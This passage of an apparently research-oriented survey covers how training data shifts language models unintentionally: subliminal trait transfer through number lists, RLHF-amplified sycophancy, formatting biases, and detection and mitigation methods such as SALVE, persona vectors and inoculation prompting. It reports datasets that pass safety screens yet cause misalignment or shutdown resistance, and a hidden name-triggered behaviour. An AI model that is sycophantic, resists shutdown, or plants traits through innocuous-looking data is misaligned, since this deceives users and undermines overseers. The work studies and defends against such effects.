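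The students' mistakes are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. After the stricter filtering, students trained on the Catholic data often preferred Eastern Orthodoxy, and students trained on the Stalin data often named Lenin. Vague hints about a topic could cause these near misses. But students trained only on numbers from a teacher that loved tigers sometimes came to prefer lions, so a near miss doesn't prove that the text contained hints.

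Some commenters wanted to reserve the term "subliminal learning" for signals that only the same model can pick up, and to call the rest subtle generalisation. Another replied that the mechanism could be the same in both cases, with many small effects adding up, and that the cases differ only in whether the data affects other models in the same way. The log-linear account is consistent with this reply, since it doesn't depend on whether a reader could have guessed the trait score. A developer who relies on people or language models to inspect the data would still care about the difference.

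For logit-linear selection, the keyword filter in the animal experiments does not rule out the possibility that visible hints carry the trait from one model to another. Removing every pair that mentions owls would leave pairs about forests at night or birds of prey, which may score highly in any model. To test this, researchers could score the same pairs with two unrelated models and compute ρ, the correlation between the scores. They could then remove the pairs that an informed judge can link to the trait and compute ρ again on the rest. If ρ stays well above zero, the models share associations that the judge cannot see. If it falls to nearly zero, visible hints probably carry the trait.

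## Correlations already present in preference data and rewards

In the selection experiments, researchers picked preference pairs to push a model towards a trait. Ordinary preference data also pushes models, because the chosen responses differ from the rejected ones in ways nobody planned. The chosen responses may be longer, use more bold text or agree with the user more often. When a model trains on a reward with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, a short derivation gives the size of the push.

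### Exponential reweighting

For a given prompt, write P for the starting model's distribution over responses, Q for the trained model's distribution, and R(r) for the reward of response r. Training tries to maximise

E_Q[R] − β · KL(Q ‖ P)

where a larger β makes drifting more costly. Now define a reweighted version of the starting model:

Q*(r) = P(r) · exp(R(r)/β) / Z, with Z = Σᵣ P(r) · exp(R(r)/β)

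Writing P in terms of Q* turns the objective into

β · log Z − β · KL(Q ‖ Q*)

Z does not depend on Q, and the KL divergence is zero when Q equals Q* and positive otherwise, so Q* is the optimal model. With β = 0.1, if one response's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of 2.7. DPO builds on the same solution, with a reward implied by the preference pairs.

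Each response's log-probability changes by the reward divided by β, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) splits the reward into a sum of terms for separate concepts, such as helpfulness, honesty or heavy formatting. Each term then adds its own amount to the log-probability, whether or not the developer meant to reward that concept.

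To get from responses to behaviours, let b(r) be 1 if a response shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The behaviour's rate changes by

Cov_P( b, exp(R/β) ) / Z

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this and a simpler version for weak training. When R/β is small, exp(R/β) is about 1 + R/β, which gives

change in rate ≈ Cov_P(b, R) / β = q(1 − q) · gap / β

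Here q is the starting rate, and the gap is the average reward of responses that show the behaviour minus the average reward of those that don't. The log-odds therefore change by about gap/β.

Suppose a behaviour appears in 30% of responses, which earn 0.2 more on average and are otherwise alike, meaning that rewards vary in the same way within the two groups. The log-odds then rise by exactly 0.2/β:

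| β | Rise in log-odds | Rate by the weak-training formula | Exact rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 34.2% | 34.4% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 72% | 76% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 114% | 96% |

In the standard model of preference data, the probability that annotators prefer one response to another is the logistic function of the difference in reward. With a difference of 0.2, the higher-reward response wins 55% of comparisons, which is easy to overlook. With β = 0.1, this difference is enough to raise the behaviour from 30% of responses to 76%.

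The average gap can also mislead when the two groups' rewards differ in more than their average. Suppose every response without the behaviour receives a reward of 0.2, while 90% of those with it receive 0 and 10% receive 1. Responses with the behaviour receive 0.1 less on average, and with β = 1 the behaviour's rate falls slightly, from 30% to 29%. With β = 0.1, the few responses that receive 1 gain so much weight that the rate rises to 99%. Shapira and colleagues similarly warn that a few very high rewards can reverse the direction of the shift under strong optimisation.

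The formula treats each prompt separately and assumes that the model can reach the optimum for each one, so it doesn't explain how a shift spreads to prompts outside the training data. A reward model explains part of the spread because it scores responses to any prompt with the same biases. DPO never computes rewards for other prompts, so any spread must come from the weights that all prompts share.

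### Longer answers

Length was the first of these side effects to attract much attention. In 2024, Singhal and colleagues reported that response length correlates with preference labels, and Park and colleagues proposed a correction to DPO that limits how much longer responses become.

The covariance formula applies to quantities as well as yes-or-no behaviours. Suppose responses average 300 words with a standard deviation of 100, rewards have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the correlation between length and reward is 0.3. The covariance is 0.3 × 100 × 0.2 = 6, so with β = 0.1 the average length increases by 6 / 0.1 = 60 words. This result is exact if length and reward are jointly normal.

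Annotators may prefer longer answers for reasons other than length. To separate length from other qualities, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model make answers longer without adding substance. The model then rewrote the longer answers back to the original style, so that both versions in each pair had been rewritten. They made similar pairs for list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each feature, and collected three human judgements per pair. Four reward models, all trained on the same 80,000 preference pairs, scored both versions.

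The reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time and the version with more structure 89.5% of the time. Their choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases over all five features, and in more than half of cases for vagueness and jargon. Length correlated at −0.09 with human preferences but at 0.67 with a trained reward model's preferences.

Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that training magnifies subtle patterns in the data, but magnification alone can't turn a weak negative correlation into a strong positive one. More likely, the reward models learned to use length as a stand-in for something people value, such as thoroughness, and kept rewarding length when the extra words added nothing.

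The problem persists despite several rounds of improvements to reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues measured five high-quality reward models and still found biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence. They also found two new biases, one towards the styles of particular language models and one related to the order of the answers.

### Agreement with the user

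Sycophancy is a more serious case, because a model that agrees with a mistaken user gives a wrong answer. In 2024, Sharma and colleagues found that people tend to prefer responses that match the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira and colleagues worked out when such a preference makes a trained model more sycophantic.

A reward model can learn to favour agreement only from comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one. Each such pair has some log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing response. If the reward model can represent the annotators' preferences exactly, it rewards agreement more than correction on average if and only if the mean of these log-odds, over the pairs that the starting model would produce, is positive.

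Counting wins can give a different answer from averaging log-odds. Suppose agreement has a 55% chance of winning in nine pairs out of ten and a 5% chance in the tenth. Annotators lean slightly towards agreement in most pairs, but they reject a few errors so strongly that the average log-odds of agreement are −0.11, and the reward favours correction.

To measure how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The responses that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the prompts.

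They then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour by having a model write several answers to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement had received higher rewards and fell on the others. They had measured the gaps on another model's responses, so the prediction did not rely on the answers it was tested on.

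For most prompts, correction earned a higher reward than sycophancy. Whether sycophancy rises overall depends on the sizes of the reward gaps and on how often the starting model already agrees, since the factor q(1 − q) makes the shift small when q is near 0 or 1. In the same experiments, a model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the supervised model it started from.

Preference data can teach sycophancy even when people prefer substance to flattery. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* (2026) reports on more than 100,000 human comparisons of chatbots. The crowd rewarded substance over flattery by 2.5 to 1, yet the pooled preferences still taught sycophancy. This is consistent with the covariance formula, in which a behaviour grows whenever its covariance with the reward is positive, even if another quality is rewarded more.

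### Formatting and tone

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all show strong biases towards lists, links, bold text and emojis. It is harder to say whether these biases are a fault, because part of the preference is legitimate. A reader looking for a recipe, for example, may well want a list.

In *What's in My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues looked for such preferences without deciding in advance what to measure. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a vector into a few interpretable features, on the differences between the two responses in each pair. They estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, holding length constant. On LMArena, a site where users compare anonymous chatbots, Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text raised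 the win rate by 19 percentage points.

Annotators have different preferences. In the Community Alignment dataset, using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered a response's win rate by 48 points, but an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. Jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit but less likely in HH-RLHF, an early dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants. Training on the pooled choices gives every user the majority's style, and combining datasets can cancel one preference or strengthen another.

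Bhalla and colleagues tested whether such features predict what a model learns. They used a supervised fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, the open dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train the OLMo 3 models. For each group of related features, they used the average difference between chosen and rejected responses to predict how the model's own responses would change after DPO. The predictions explained 90% of the variance in the changes overall, but 58% when made for particular kinds of prompt.

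These forecasts are impressive, but the test prompts also came from Dolci. They show that a model learns the visible differences in its preference data, which is less surprising than a change on unrelated prompts. The learned uses of bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal rules and dashes were also hard to separate. When Bhalla and colleagues intervened in training to reduce one of them, the others usually declined too.

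The main difference from the planted cases is that anyone who looks for the correlated feature in ordinary preference data can often see it in individual examples, but nobody has a list of the features to look for. The number sequences contained no trace of owls, but the researchers knew which trait to test for.

### Tracing a behaviour to its training pairs

If a few preference pairs cause an unwanted behaviour, removing them should reduce it. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) tests this on a behaviour that arose by accident. After DPO, OLMo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests that it had refused before, but only when the request came with a formatting instruction such as a word limit.

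The method averages, over 150 prompts, the difference in the model's activations between its compliant answers after DPO and its refusals before it. It compares this average with the difference in activations between the chosen and rejected responses in each training pair. Pairs whose difference points in the same direction as this average rank highest. In the top-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied with a dubious request and the rejected one refused.

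The researchers then changed the dataset of 378,000 pairs, repeated DPO from the same starting point and tested the models on 120 real user prompts:

| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs with a response from any of four source models | 84% |

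Swapping the labels slightly lowered scores on a mathematics test, and both removing and swapping the ranked pairs made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. The dataset's responses came from 20 language models. Different ways of ranking these models picked different sets of four to remove, so the last result doesn't show that any particular model was the cause.

Far fewer changes can be enough for a reward model. The strongest preference Movva and colleagues found on LMArena was against refusals, which lowered the win rate by 31 points. Many of these refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, and the preferred alternative was often unsafe. Swapping the labels on the 1,000 pairs that showed this pattern most strongly raised a reward model's accuracy on safety questions from 8.9% to 46.2% (chance is 25%). Its accuracy in other areas hardly changed. Movva and colleagues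 did not train a language model on the corrected reward, so the effect on actual answers is unknown.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a companion to the work on Dolci, describes several side effects that appear only on narrow groups of prompts. After DPO, the model praised users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics, although broad sycophancy tests had shown almost no change. It also added many more links when asked for resources on sensitive topics, and nearly all of them were invented. The training had rewarded answers that looked helpful, and plausible links can make an answer look helpful if the judge doesn't check them.

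Bhalla and colleagues reduced these narrow behaviours on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically reliable. In one case, they removed preference pairs that rewarded an odd genre of fan fiction, but DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They found many more similar examples in the data from the earlier supervised stage. The remaining pairs that reward fiction in general could have strengthened a tendency the model already had.

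Filtering out training examples can also fail when the relevant ones seem obvious. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes attempts to remove habits that OLMo models acquire in supervised fine-tuning. One such habit is saying "Your feelings are valid". Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", but removing the 10% of documents that attribution methods flagged did not make the model say the phrase less often. For most behaviours, no method did better than removing documents at random.

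### A shift without visible examples

A shift can be unintended and still be related to the training content. In preference pairs, the relevant content is the difference between the chosen and rejected responses. If the chosen responses are longer, a shift toward longer answers is related to the content, even if nobody wanted it. A shift is unrelated when the chosen responses show the trait no more than the rejected ones do, and when removing the examples that visibly show the trait doesn't remove the shift.

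By this standard, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) give the best natural example in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked models 1,000 factual questions that all the models could answer correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a demand for a correction. OLMo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after.

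The preference data, again from Dolci, contains little sign of this. Only 4% of it consists of conversations with more than one turn. In 11 of those conversations the user corrects a fact, and in none of the 11 does the model give in to a false correction. A language model judge labelled 5.93% of chosen responses and 6.41% of rejected ones as agreeing with the user's stance. When just one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time. An annotator bias towards agreement, as in Shapira and colleagues' theory, therefore can't explain the rise.

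Blank and colleagues traced most of it to the models that wrote the responses. In about half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model gives in to pressure 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels lowered it to 0.6%.

If model C writes every chosen response and model D every rejected one, the reward that best fits the labels is log C(r) − log D(r). Exponential reweighting suggests that training on this reward favours whatever C does more often than D, including behaviour that few of the training prompts would bring out. Blank and colleagues trained 15 student models on preference pairs written by different combinations of nine models. The log ratio of the two writing models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variance in the students'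 sycophancy rates.

The fit is good, but larger models are often both more capable and more sycophantic, so the ratio may partly reflect a difference in model size. Testing pairs of equally capable models with different sycophancy rates would separate the two. The results also support the theory's predicted direction more clearly than its predicted amount. Swapping the labels exactly reverses the first training step, which would suggest equal and opposite shifts, but the log-odds rose by about 1.4 with the original labels and fell by about 3.1 with the swapped ones.

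Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone produced less than half the increase that DPO did. Six other methods that contrast good and bad responses matched or exceeded DPO's increase, so the contrast between the two writers seems to matter more than the chosen text.

No small group of pairs was responsible for the sycophancy. Blank and colleagues used Goodfire's ranking method to remove up to 60,000 pairs, and sycophancy did not fall. They also tried logit-linear selection, which worked on Tulu 2.5, on the pairs written by the two Qwen models. Training on the 25,000 pairs with the highest scores for sycophancy made the model at most slightly more sycophantic than training on 25,000 random ones.

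This is what we would expect if nearly every pair pushes in the same direction. If the pushes average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the top fifth average 1.28, only 28% more than a random sample. Selection makes a much larger difference when the dataset's average is close to zero. The results from random samples of the Qwen pairs are consistent with this. Sycophancy grew steadily with sample size and reached the full dataset's level at about 75,000 pairs, so a developer could discard over 70% of Dolci without reducing sycophancy.

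The evidence covers only students with 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of test. Even if the shift is unrelated to agreement in the data, it may still come from another visible feature, the data's tone. The large model's responses may be more accommodating in ways that a judge of agreement would miss, and an accommodating model may give in more easily when challenged. Rewriting the chosen and rejected responses in the same tone, while keeping their content, would test this.

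## Predicting, detecting and reducing unwanted shifts

Developers usually find off-target shifts by testing the finished model, sometimes only after they have released it. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a dataset meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills made the model more dishonest, and that this was discovered after deployment. Checking the data before training would take fewer resources, but reading the examples is a poor way to predict these shifts.

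### Why reading the examples fails

Unwanted shifts are hard to detect partly because each example contains so little evidence of them. For example, the owl teacher's system prompt moves the probability of one of two digits from 50% to 52%. A reader who knows the exact probabilities for both this teacher and a neutral one can tell which of them wrote a list of 30 digits at best 54% of the time. With 400 lists from the same teacher, this rises to 99%. A reviewer who passes or fails each example separately doesn't combine the evidence across examples.

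People reading a training dataset don't know the model's probabilities, so they have to rely on what the text seems to be about. Ye and colleagues built 6,575 datasets of about 150 examples each, many of which look like ordinary training data. Training on any one of them gives the small model Qwen3-1.7B at least one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or talking as if it were the 19th century. Twenty-one machine-learning researchers each read eight datasets and chose from the list a behaviour they expected each dataset to cause. Most datasets cause several of the behaviours, so a random pick was right half the time. The researchers were right 63% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time.

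Both scores overstate predictive skill. About 67% of the datasets made the model resist shutdown, so anyone who gave that answer every time would have beaten the researchers. If only the behaviour each dataset was built to cause counts as correct, the researchers scored 21% and GPT-5.6 Sol 57%, compared with 12.5% for chance. However, much of the search favoured datasets whose effects are hard to guess, so readers may do better on datasets that weren't selected this way.

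### Scoring a dataset for a named trait

A developer who knows which trait to worry about can compute the total directly. This takes the model, the dataset and a system prompt that describes the trait. The forecast adds up how far each example's trait score exceeds the average score of the model's own answers:

predicted push = Σᵢ [ score(pᵢ, rᵢ) − average score of the model's own answers to pᵢ ]

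For preference pairs, the rejected response's score replaces the average. The sign of the total gives the expected direction of the shift.

The evidence for this forecast is indirect. The selection experiments on Tulu 2.5 compared high-scoring pairs with random ones, which shows that the score is useful for choosing pairs but not how closely the total correlates with the size of the shift across unselected datasets. The evidence is weaker for single responses. Ye and colleagues used the trait score to pick the highest-scoring examples from an ordinary supervised dataset, once for each of their eight behaviours. Only four of the eight datasets reliably caused the behaviour, so a high total was a false alarm half the time, although the datasets and the model were small.

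Another score, which takes more compute, applies Nadaf's measurement of the first training step to single examples. It measures how much one training step on an example would raise the log-probability of answers that show the behaviour, relative to neutral answers. Ye and colleagues used this score as a reward to train a model that rewrites ordinary responses, and the rewritten datasets caused the target behaviours fairly consistently. The first training step is therefore a good enough guide for building such data. However, Ye and colleagues tested several versions of the rewriting model and kept the best, which is easier than predicting the effect of a given dataset.

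### Persona vectors and the projection of training data

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 and proposed using them to steer models, monitor fine-tuning and filter training data. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes how to extract one. The model answers the same questions under a prompt that brings out the trait and under a prompt that suppresses it. A judge model discards answers that are incoherent or don't follow the prompt. The persona vector is the average activation over the remaining answers with the trait, minus the average over those without it.

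To score a training response, take its average activation h̄ at the same layer and project it onto the vector:

projection = ⟨h̄(p, r), v⟩ / ‖v‖

As with the trait score, the useful measure is the response's projection minus that of the model's own answer to the same prompt. The two methods should agree on a response that flatters the user, because the sycophantic prompt makes the response more probable and the model's activations while reading it should resemble those for sycophantic answers. They may disagree on number lists, because an owl prompt can make a list more probable even if reading the list produces no owl-like activations. In that case, the projection would miss the list.

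The log-linear account assumes that trait directions exist before fine-tuning. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found evidence for this by extracting vectors for evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The vector for evil reached its full effect early, while the one for humour had only a weak effect even at the end of pretraining. Vectors extracted early in pretraining still steered the finished chat model. Results for a second model, Apertus-8B, were similar.

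However, a vector extracted from one version of a model may not be reliable for scoring data for every later version. The earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones. If activations are spread evenly in all directions, projections onto two such vectors also have a correlation of about 0.3. An early vector can still push a model towards a trait, but it is a poor basis for ranking training examples.

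Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, use the activations of the training data without extracting a trait vector. They average the model's activations at the last token of each training example, multiply the average by a strength α, and add it to the activations of the untrained model while it answers test questions. The answers serve as a forecast of what the model will say after fine-tuning. The training data consisted of text about other subjects, filtered to remove any sign of a preference for a particular animal, place or person. The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-14B's answers that named the target as a favourite:

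| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The forecast has the right direction for three of the four targets, but is far too low for Reagan. The exception is New York, whose rate fell after fine-tuning on the biased data. Fine-tuning on neutral data lowered the rate even further, to 0.8%, so compared with that control, the biased data did favour New York, as the forecast implied.

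A bigger problem is the choice of α. Wang and colleagues tried strengths from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, but a developer could not know before training which strength would work best. Using only four examples and α = 1, the method forecast a rise for Reagan from 9.4% to 15.6%. Very weak signals need many examples to average out the noise, so this text probably still contained fairly strong hints.

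When the training data shows the trait openly, a developer can use a partial test to predict how far it will spread. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often fine-tuned models show a trait on prompts similar to the training prompts and on prompts from other domains. After a probit transformation, which stretches the ends of the probability scale much as log-odds do, the two rates often lie on a straight line across models and training settings. Suppose the line has a slope of 1 and an offset of −1. A model that shows the trait in 50% of its answers within the training domain would then show it in 16% outside that domain, and a model at 90% would show it in 61%. This method doesn't help with carrier data, such as lists of numbers that pass on a love of owls, because the lists don't openly show the trait and so give no rate to measure.

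### SALVE: searching for the prompt behind a dataset

The methods above can only check for traits or behaviours that somebody has thought to test. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* removes this requirement with a method called SALVE, which searches for the system prompt that best accounts for a dataset. The summed trait score of a prompt s is

Σᵢ log Pr(rᵢ | pᵢ, s) − Σᵢ log Pr(rᵢ | pᵢ)

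The second sum doesn't depend on s, so the prompt with the highest total is the one under which the original model gives the dataset the highest probability. If a prompted teacher generated the data, the teacher's own prompt scores highest on average, for the same reason that an owl teacher's lists score at least as high for owls as for eagles.

Trying every possible prompt is impossible, so SALVE works in three steps:

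1. It replaces the system prompt with 128 trainable vectors, called a soft prompt, and adjusts them by gradient descent until the frozen model predicts the dataset well.
2. With the soft prompt in place, it asks the model to state its system prompt.
3. It builds the answer one sentence at a time. In each round it samples 16 continuations of each of the four best partial prompts, measures how well the model predicts 256 training examples under each, and keeps the best four.

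*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* tests SALVE on number sequences from Qwen2.5-7B teachers that loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls, with five runs per animal. A lower loss means that the model predicts the numbers better under that prompt:

| System prompt | Loss on the numbers | Answers naming the animal | Recovered prompts naming the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own | 0.410 | 98% | – |
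| None | 0.523 | 4% | – |
| Found by SALVE | 0.437 | 88% | 18 of 20 |
| Found by the best direct search over tokens | 0.452 | 9% | 0 of 20 |
| Proposed by GPT-5.4-mini | 0.551 | 9% | 0 of 20 |

One prompt from the cat data described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". The direct search found strings of gibberish that achieved 63% of the loss reduction from the teacher's own prompt but had almost no effect on answers about animals. Much of a system prompt's effect on a list of numbers evidently has nothing to do with the prompt's subject, so a low loss alone doesn't identify the trait. SALVE seems to succeed because it also requires the model to put the soft prompt into words.

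GPT-5.4-mini proposed prompts after seeing examples from the data and the scores of its earlier attempts. A control shows that it failed because the teacher's instruction was not evident in the output. When the instruction was to use only the digits 6 and 7, which is easy to see in the output, GPT-5.4-mini recovered it in all five runs.

Llama students hardly learned their teachers' animal preferences under the standard training recipe, but SALVE usually identified those preferences from the same numbers. These are not necessarily false alarms, because a dataset that is harmless under one recipe may be harmful under another. Llama students did learn the preferences when their system prompt included 16 random tokens, or when training updated only the matrix that turns tokens into vectors.

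The method is much less reliable when the teacher got its preference from a steering vector. Only 22 of 108 runs returned a prompt that named the animal. In another 36, such a prompt was among the candidates, but the search returned one that fitted the data better. A short text may be unable to describe everything a steering vector does.

For preference pairs, SALVE minimises the DPO loss instead. The researchers ran it on the 25,000 pairs selected for sycophancy and the 25,000 selected for misalignment, using five models and three runs each. Claude Sonnet 5 read each recovered prompt ten times, each time listing five behaviours that training might have caused, and a judge checked whether each list included the right one. For sycophancy, every model had at least one prompt for which eight or more of the ten lists included the right behaviour, but the average over all 15 prompts was only 62%.

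Prompts recovered from random pairs almost always scored zero. However, one of these runs returned an empty prompt, and Claude still listed sycophancy in four of ten attempts, so a moderate score for such a common fault is weak evidence. Some prompts also contain invented details, such as a sycophantic prompt that mentions being "very judgmental about carbs". Before acting on an unexpected prompt, a developer would need to train a model on the data and test it for the behaviour.

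All the main test datasets had a planted trait, usually one that a single prompt could describe. Ordinary data pushes a model in many directions at once, and a single prompt may capture only the most prominent one.

### Filtering by score

If effects simply add up, a developer can remove the highest-scoring examples until the total push is zero. The number to remove depends on how the scores are distributed. With 10,000 examples whose pushes average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 1, the total is 200, and removing the top 72 brings it to about zero. If the scores have a correlation of only 0.3 with the actual pushes, it takes about 280. For the weak owl teacher with two digits, the filter would have to remove about 12% of the lists. If nearly every example pushes the same way, no filter can bring the total to zero and leave a usable dataset.

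Experiments with other scores fit this pattern. Filtering almost eliminated the preference for elephants in Long and Paulo's students, but did not reduce the sycophancy that OLMo 3 learned from its preference data.

Most filters in use check training data for harmful content, not for how the data will shift a model's output probabilities. They can reduce the risk from openly harmful examples. But in October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

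### Inoculation prompting

A developer can keep the examples, train on them with an added system prompt that states the unwanted trait, and leave the prompt out when the model is in use. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) named this method and tested it on several kinds of data.

The log-linear account explains why training with a system prompt s that elicits the trait should work. With s, the model's own answers already show the trait, so an example pushes the model towards the trait only if it scores higher than those answers. For example, if the owl teacher's student trains with the teacher's prompt, its own lists already score as high as the teacher's, so training on the teacher's lists doesn't push it further towards owls.

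In the simplest experiment, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer mathematics questions in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often still in capitals. When the prompt instead included an instruction to capitalise, the model learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals.

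For emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". It greatly reduced misaligned answers after training on insecure code, on cheating in simple tasks, and on odd tastes in art and music. The models still wrote insecure code, so the method blocked the broad shift without removing the narrow skill. A similar prompt that mentioned code but not flaws didn't have this effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that the educational framing in the original insecure-code experiments also worked as an inoculation.

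The method also worked on number sequences from an owl-loving GPT-4.1 teacher. Ordinary training on these sequences raised the share of answers naming the owl from about 10% to 25%. Training prompts that mentioned a love of owls prevented this increase, as did "You hate owls", but a prompt about loving birds did not. Tan and colleagues infer that the student learns to make the word "owl" more prominent, regardless of sentiment. That fits poorly with the finding that students of cat-loving teachers never name the cat as their least favourite animal. Under the log-linear account, loving and hating owls could instead have opposite effects on answers about animals but similar effects on lists of numbers. Computing the lists' trait scores under both prompts would test this explanation.

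If inoculation works by making the data less surprising, prompts that bring out the behaviour more strongly before training should inoculate better. Wichers and colleagues tested this in four settings in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper with the same main title. The correlation between how strongly a prompt brought out the behaviour and how well it inoculated ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. In one setting, prompts that produced no extra sycophancy never worked, but three that produced a lot of it also worked poorly, which the theory doesn't explain.

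Finding a strong prompt can be difficult because models trained to be safe may refuse to play a harmful role. In tests reported in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), prompts meant to bring out bad advice or broad misalignment often failed. The best of ten rewordings asked the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

Some prompts can still bring out the trait in inoculated models. Tan and colleagues got misaligned answers from models inoculated against insecure code by telling them "You are evil" and, more surprisingly, "You write secure code". *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that brought a behaviour back most strongly produced activations similar to those in the inoculated training context. Similarity of activations predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity of wording or meaning. The evidence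 is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models. It is consistent with a shift in the model's state under the training prompt that leaves φ(∅) mostly unchanged, but the log-linear account cannot predict which other prompts share that shift.

### Steering during training

Preventative steering applies the same idea with a persona vector in place of a prompt. The developer adds the vector during training, which pushes the model towards the unwanted trait, and removes it afterwards. Because the vector is already pushing the model that way, training changes the weights less in that direction. The log-linear account predicts that a stronger vector will leave less of the trait in the trained model. It also predicts side effects, since other behaviours may overlap with the same direction.

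Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi recommended the method in 2025 because it preserves accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, checked whether it also preserves a model's refusals. They fine-tuned three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers, with steering strengths from 0 to 3. Without steering, the models scored 89% to 100% for the trait in their training data. The table shows the scores at strength 3, and how often harmful requests from the HarmBench test succeeded after training on hallucinated answers:

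| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination | Harmful requests, strength 0 | Harmful requests, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Steering only partly suppressed the traits, and steering with the hallucination vector changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 percentage points in any series of runs, so a knowledge test would not have detected the change.

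This side effect was mostly beneficial. Tang and colleagues suggest that training on hallucinated answers had weakened the models' refusals, and that steering partly reversed this. But steering against sycophancy raised the success rate of harmful requests in Llama from 8.2% to 11.9%, and scores on different safety tests often moved in opposite directions. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small changes may be due to chance.

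### Mixing in other data

Adding data without the trait should weaken a shift. These clean examples contribute little or nothing towards the trait, and once the model has shifted, its own answers score higher than the clean examples, so training on the clean examples pushes it back. If the examples' effects simply add, replacing a quarter of the dataset with clean examples should remove roughly a quarter of the shift in log-odds. A shift that would have raised a preference for cats from 2% to 68% would then still raise it to about 40%.

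The actual reduction can be much larger. Simon Schrodi and colleagues found that subliminal transfer almost disappeared when an unbiased teacher wrote 25% of the data. In similar mixtures of number lists, SALVE began to name the animal at about the proportion of biased data where students began to prefer it.

Fine-tuning on clean data can also hide a shift from standard tests. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. Only 0.1% of its answers to the eight standard questions were misaligned, but misaligned answers returned on two of those questions when the system prompt resembled the coding data.

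In these cases, the biased data had an effect on its own, and clean data reduced it or confined it to certain prompts. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that clean data can also bring out an effect that the biased data alone doesn't have. A Qwen3-8B teacher instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. A student trained on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name. A student trained on the combined lists answered 72% of prompts from Michael in German, and none from anyone else.

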